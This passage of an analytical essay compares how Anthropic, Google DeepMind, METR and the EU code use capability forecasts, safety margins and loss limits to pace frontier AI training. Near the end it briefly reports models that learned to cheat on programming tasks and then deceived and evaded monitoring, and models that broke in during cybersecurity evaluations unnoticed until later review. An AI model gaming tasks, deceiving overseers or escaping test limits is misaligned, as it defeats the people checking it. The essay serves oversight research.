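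The same calendar interval can cover very different amounts of progress. At the ninefold yearly rate, effective compute grows 1.7 times in three months, which in the example gives a 3% chance of crossing the threshold, and 3 times in six months, which gives a 10% chance. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, so that one year brought two years' worth, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. It would then grow ninefold in six months, with a 45% chance of crossing the threshold.

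The definition of one threshold now includes a forecast. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost. It also does so if it observes *or expects* progress at double the normal rate, AI plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The normal rate must be the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

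The 2024 speed-up shows how much this depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates it at 90% on its own index, close to a doubling, but only 40% on METR's time horizons. Both increases roughly coincided with the growth of reinforcement learning, so neither would have met the condition about AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Outside reviewers have already disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data. If people with that much access cannot agree on whether a model has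 crossed a threshold, a forecast of when a future model will cross it has an extra source of error that more compute data cannot remove.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also notes, as one limit of its case on misalignment, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. GovAI, a British research centre, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

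Google DeepMind's 2024 framework followed the same structure as Anthropic's early rules but used different numbers. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned to set the pass marks of its early warning evaluations low enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. The 2025 revision replaced the fixed intervals with regular testing. The company said it might test more often or adjust the pass marks if progress made its buffer inadequate.

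Such a pass mark needs one margin for the step and another for the error. With a standard error of 0.4 and a 1% limit, these are factors of 6 and 8.5, so the alarm has to go off when a model is still 51 times short of the threshold in effective compute. In the invented family whose logistic curve reaches 50% at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that corresponds to a score of about 16%. An alarm set at 40% would go off when the model was only about 2.7 times short, even though 40% sounds comfortably below 50%.

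### Permission to scale, and the European code

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, gives forecasts a more formal role. A developer first fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to pass a set of benchmarks that are cheap to run. It sets the pass marks well below the scores of human experts and frontier models. Once a model exceeds any pass mark, stricter rules apply.

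Those rules include a "pre-scaleup safety case". Before training a leading model further, the developer must argue in writing that the next scale-up will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. The argument is based on test results, scaling laws and records of what the model did in tests. A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer may not scale beyond what it allows. The developer repeats its full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

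METR gives no figure for the safety margin. To use the calculation above, a reviewer could ask the developer for m, s and g, and for a record of earlier forecasts to support them. Without that record, s is a guess. The permitted step is very sensitive to s. If the developer in the example claims a standard error of 0.2, a 1% limit allows a 3.4-fold step. A standard error of 0.4 allows a 1.17-fold step, and one above 0.43 allows none. The developer has a commercial reason to choose a smaller number, so the reviewer needs to check s most carefully.

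The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for forecasts of dates. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories with the most capable models define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also choose when to run lighter tests between full assessments, which may depend on time, compute or stage of development.

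The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The last requirement is unusual because developers must learn from their own errors. A signatory whose earlier forecasts had been six months late on average would struggle to defend a margin of only two months. However, the code sets no minimum margin. Signatories also need to publish only a summary of their framework, so outsiders may never be able to compare the forecast dates with what happened.

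| Rule | When to test | Role of the forecast | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, or 3 months | Implied in the buffer | 6× |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4×, or 6 months of post-training gains | Informal, as part of each full assessment | No fixed size |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | An expected doubling of progress can count as crossing | No fixed size |
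| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6×, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Sets the pass mark of early warning tests | "Adequate" |
| METR template | Every 4×, or 6 months | Required for permission to scale | Left to developer and reviewer |
| EU code, 2025 | Trigger points that the developer chooses | Dates for the next risk tier | "Appropriate" |

### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki proposes a series of limits, the first based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers can forecast much better than any dangerous skill. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. His post does not set a value for the first one.

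A loss limit needs little safety margin. Suppose developers agreed not to train below a loss of 0.70, and a scaling ladder predicted a planned run's final loss with a standard error of 1%. A developer that planned for a loss of 0.716 would have a 1% chance of crossing the limit. Loss falls by that 0.016 difference in about five weeks at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated. Developers can also measure loss throughout pretraining and stop at the limit, so they don't have to rely on the forecast for safety.

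Most of the uncertainty is about what the limit means. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A developer could also continue post-training a model that had already reached the limit. In the formula, a loss limit tightly constrains k but does not constrain g.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a uniform limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic earlier. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a common test text.

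In the comments on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss while barely reducing the abilities they care about. He prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. He would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules. While a limit on training holds, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the first run after it ends can use all of them at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year's pause, a run with the same compute as before would be a threefold step, which in the example has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold.

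People who study the pace of AI progress were more positive. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture, but still wants every frontier developer to publish its perplexity scores, starting with comparisons between models in the same family.

Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures. He says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors) without human oversight. According to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on his post, Kaplan wants to base pacing on several measures, including a model's overall ability after post-training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

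The commentary also gives a reason for Kaplan's worry that a loss limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. In Anthropic research from November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and to evade monitoring in other settings.

Kaplan's approach covers more of the danger, but its measures would be harder for developers to forecast. Researchers have fitted loss curves that predict results to within 1%, whereas Anthropic has no such record for predicting a model's tendency to evade monitoring. A developer could not easily plan a training run to stay just below a limit on that tendency, and would learn whether it had succeeded only by testing the finished model. The two proposals could be combined, with a loss limit determining when developers must pause and test, and measurements taken after post-training determining whether they may continue.

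### Can a forecast replace a test?

Under METR's template, a developer can train a larger model on the basis of a forecast. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, forecasts were only one input to an assessment based on tests. The difference matters most near a threshold, where tests are most dangerous to run.

The first reason to rely on forecasts there is that accidents have happened during testing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it had discovered its models' break-ins only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident. Tests can also miss real dangers. A developer that stopped well short of the forecast threshold would avoid both problems.

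However, forecasts are least informative near the threshold. With a standard error of 0.4, a developer can be 99% sure that a model is below the threshold only if the forecast places it at least 8.5 times short in effective compute, and 99% sure that it is above only if the forecast places it at least 8.5 times beyond. Between those points is a 73-fold range where the forecast can't give 99% confidence either way. At ninefold growth a year, models would take almost two years to cross it. Pimpale and colleagues chose their method by backtest and still missed by 16 points on Cybench, so there is little reason to assume that the range is narrower for a dangerous skill.

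A developer can still act on a forecast inside that range by treating the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule for tests. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would apply the stronger protections anyway, and it expected that this might happen long before a model was demonstrably close. Under the same rule for forecasts, a developer could add protection based on a forecast alone but would still need tests to justify going without it, because an error there would leave a dangerous model unprotected. The drawback is that some models would be protected a year or two before they need it.

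If a developer does test the new model, the forecast determines how good the test has to be. Suppose the forecast gives a fourfold step a 16% chance of crossing the threshold, and the developer runs a test that detects 90% of models that have crossed. If the test finds no sign of danger, the chance that the new model has crossed falls to about 1.9%. If later gains had raised the chance before testing to 77%, the same result would still leave a 25% chance that the model had crossed.

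| Chance of crossing, from the forecast | Share of dangerous models the test must detect to leave a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 4% | 76% |
| 16% | 95% |
| 77% | 99.7% |

Nobody has measured the detection rate of a test for a serious biological or cyber threshold, and 99.7% is probably unachievable. A developer that wants to rely on an ordinary test therefore has to take small steps.

The calculation assumes that the forecast and the test fail independently, but they often won't. If testers use the same weak tools on the small models and the new one, the forecast will put the threshold too far away and the test will miss the danger for the same reason. The calculation will then make the new model look safer than it is. The errors would be less correlated if a separate team used its own tools to elicit the new model's capabilities, as Glazunov and Brand did with Meta's benchmark.
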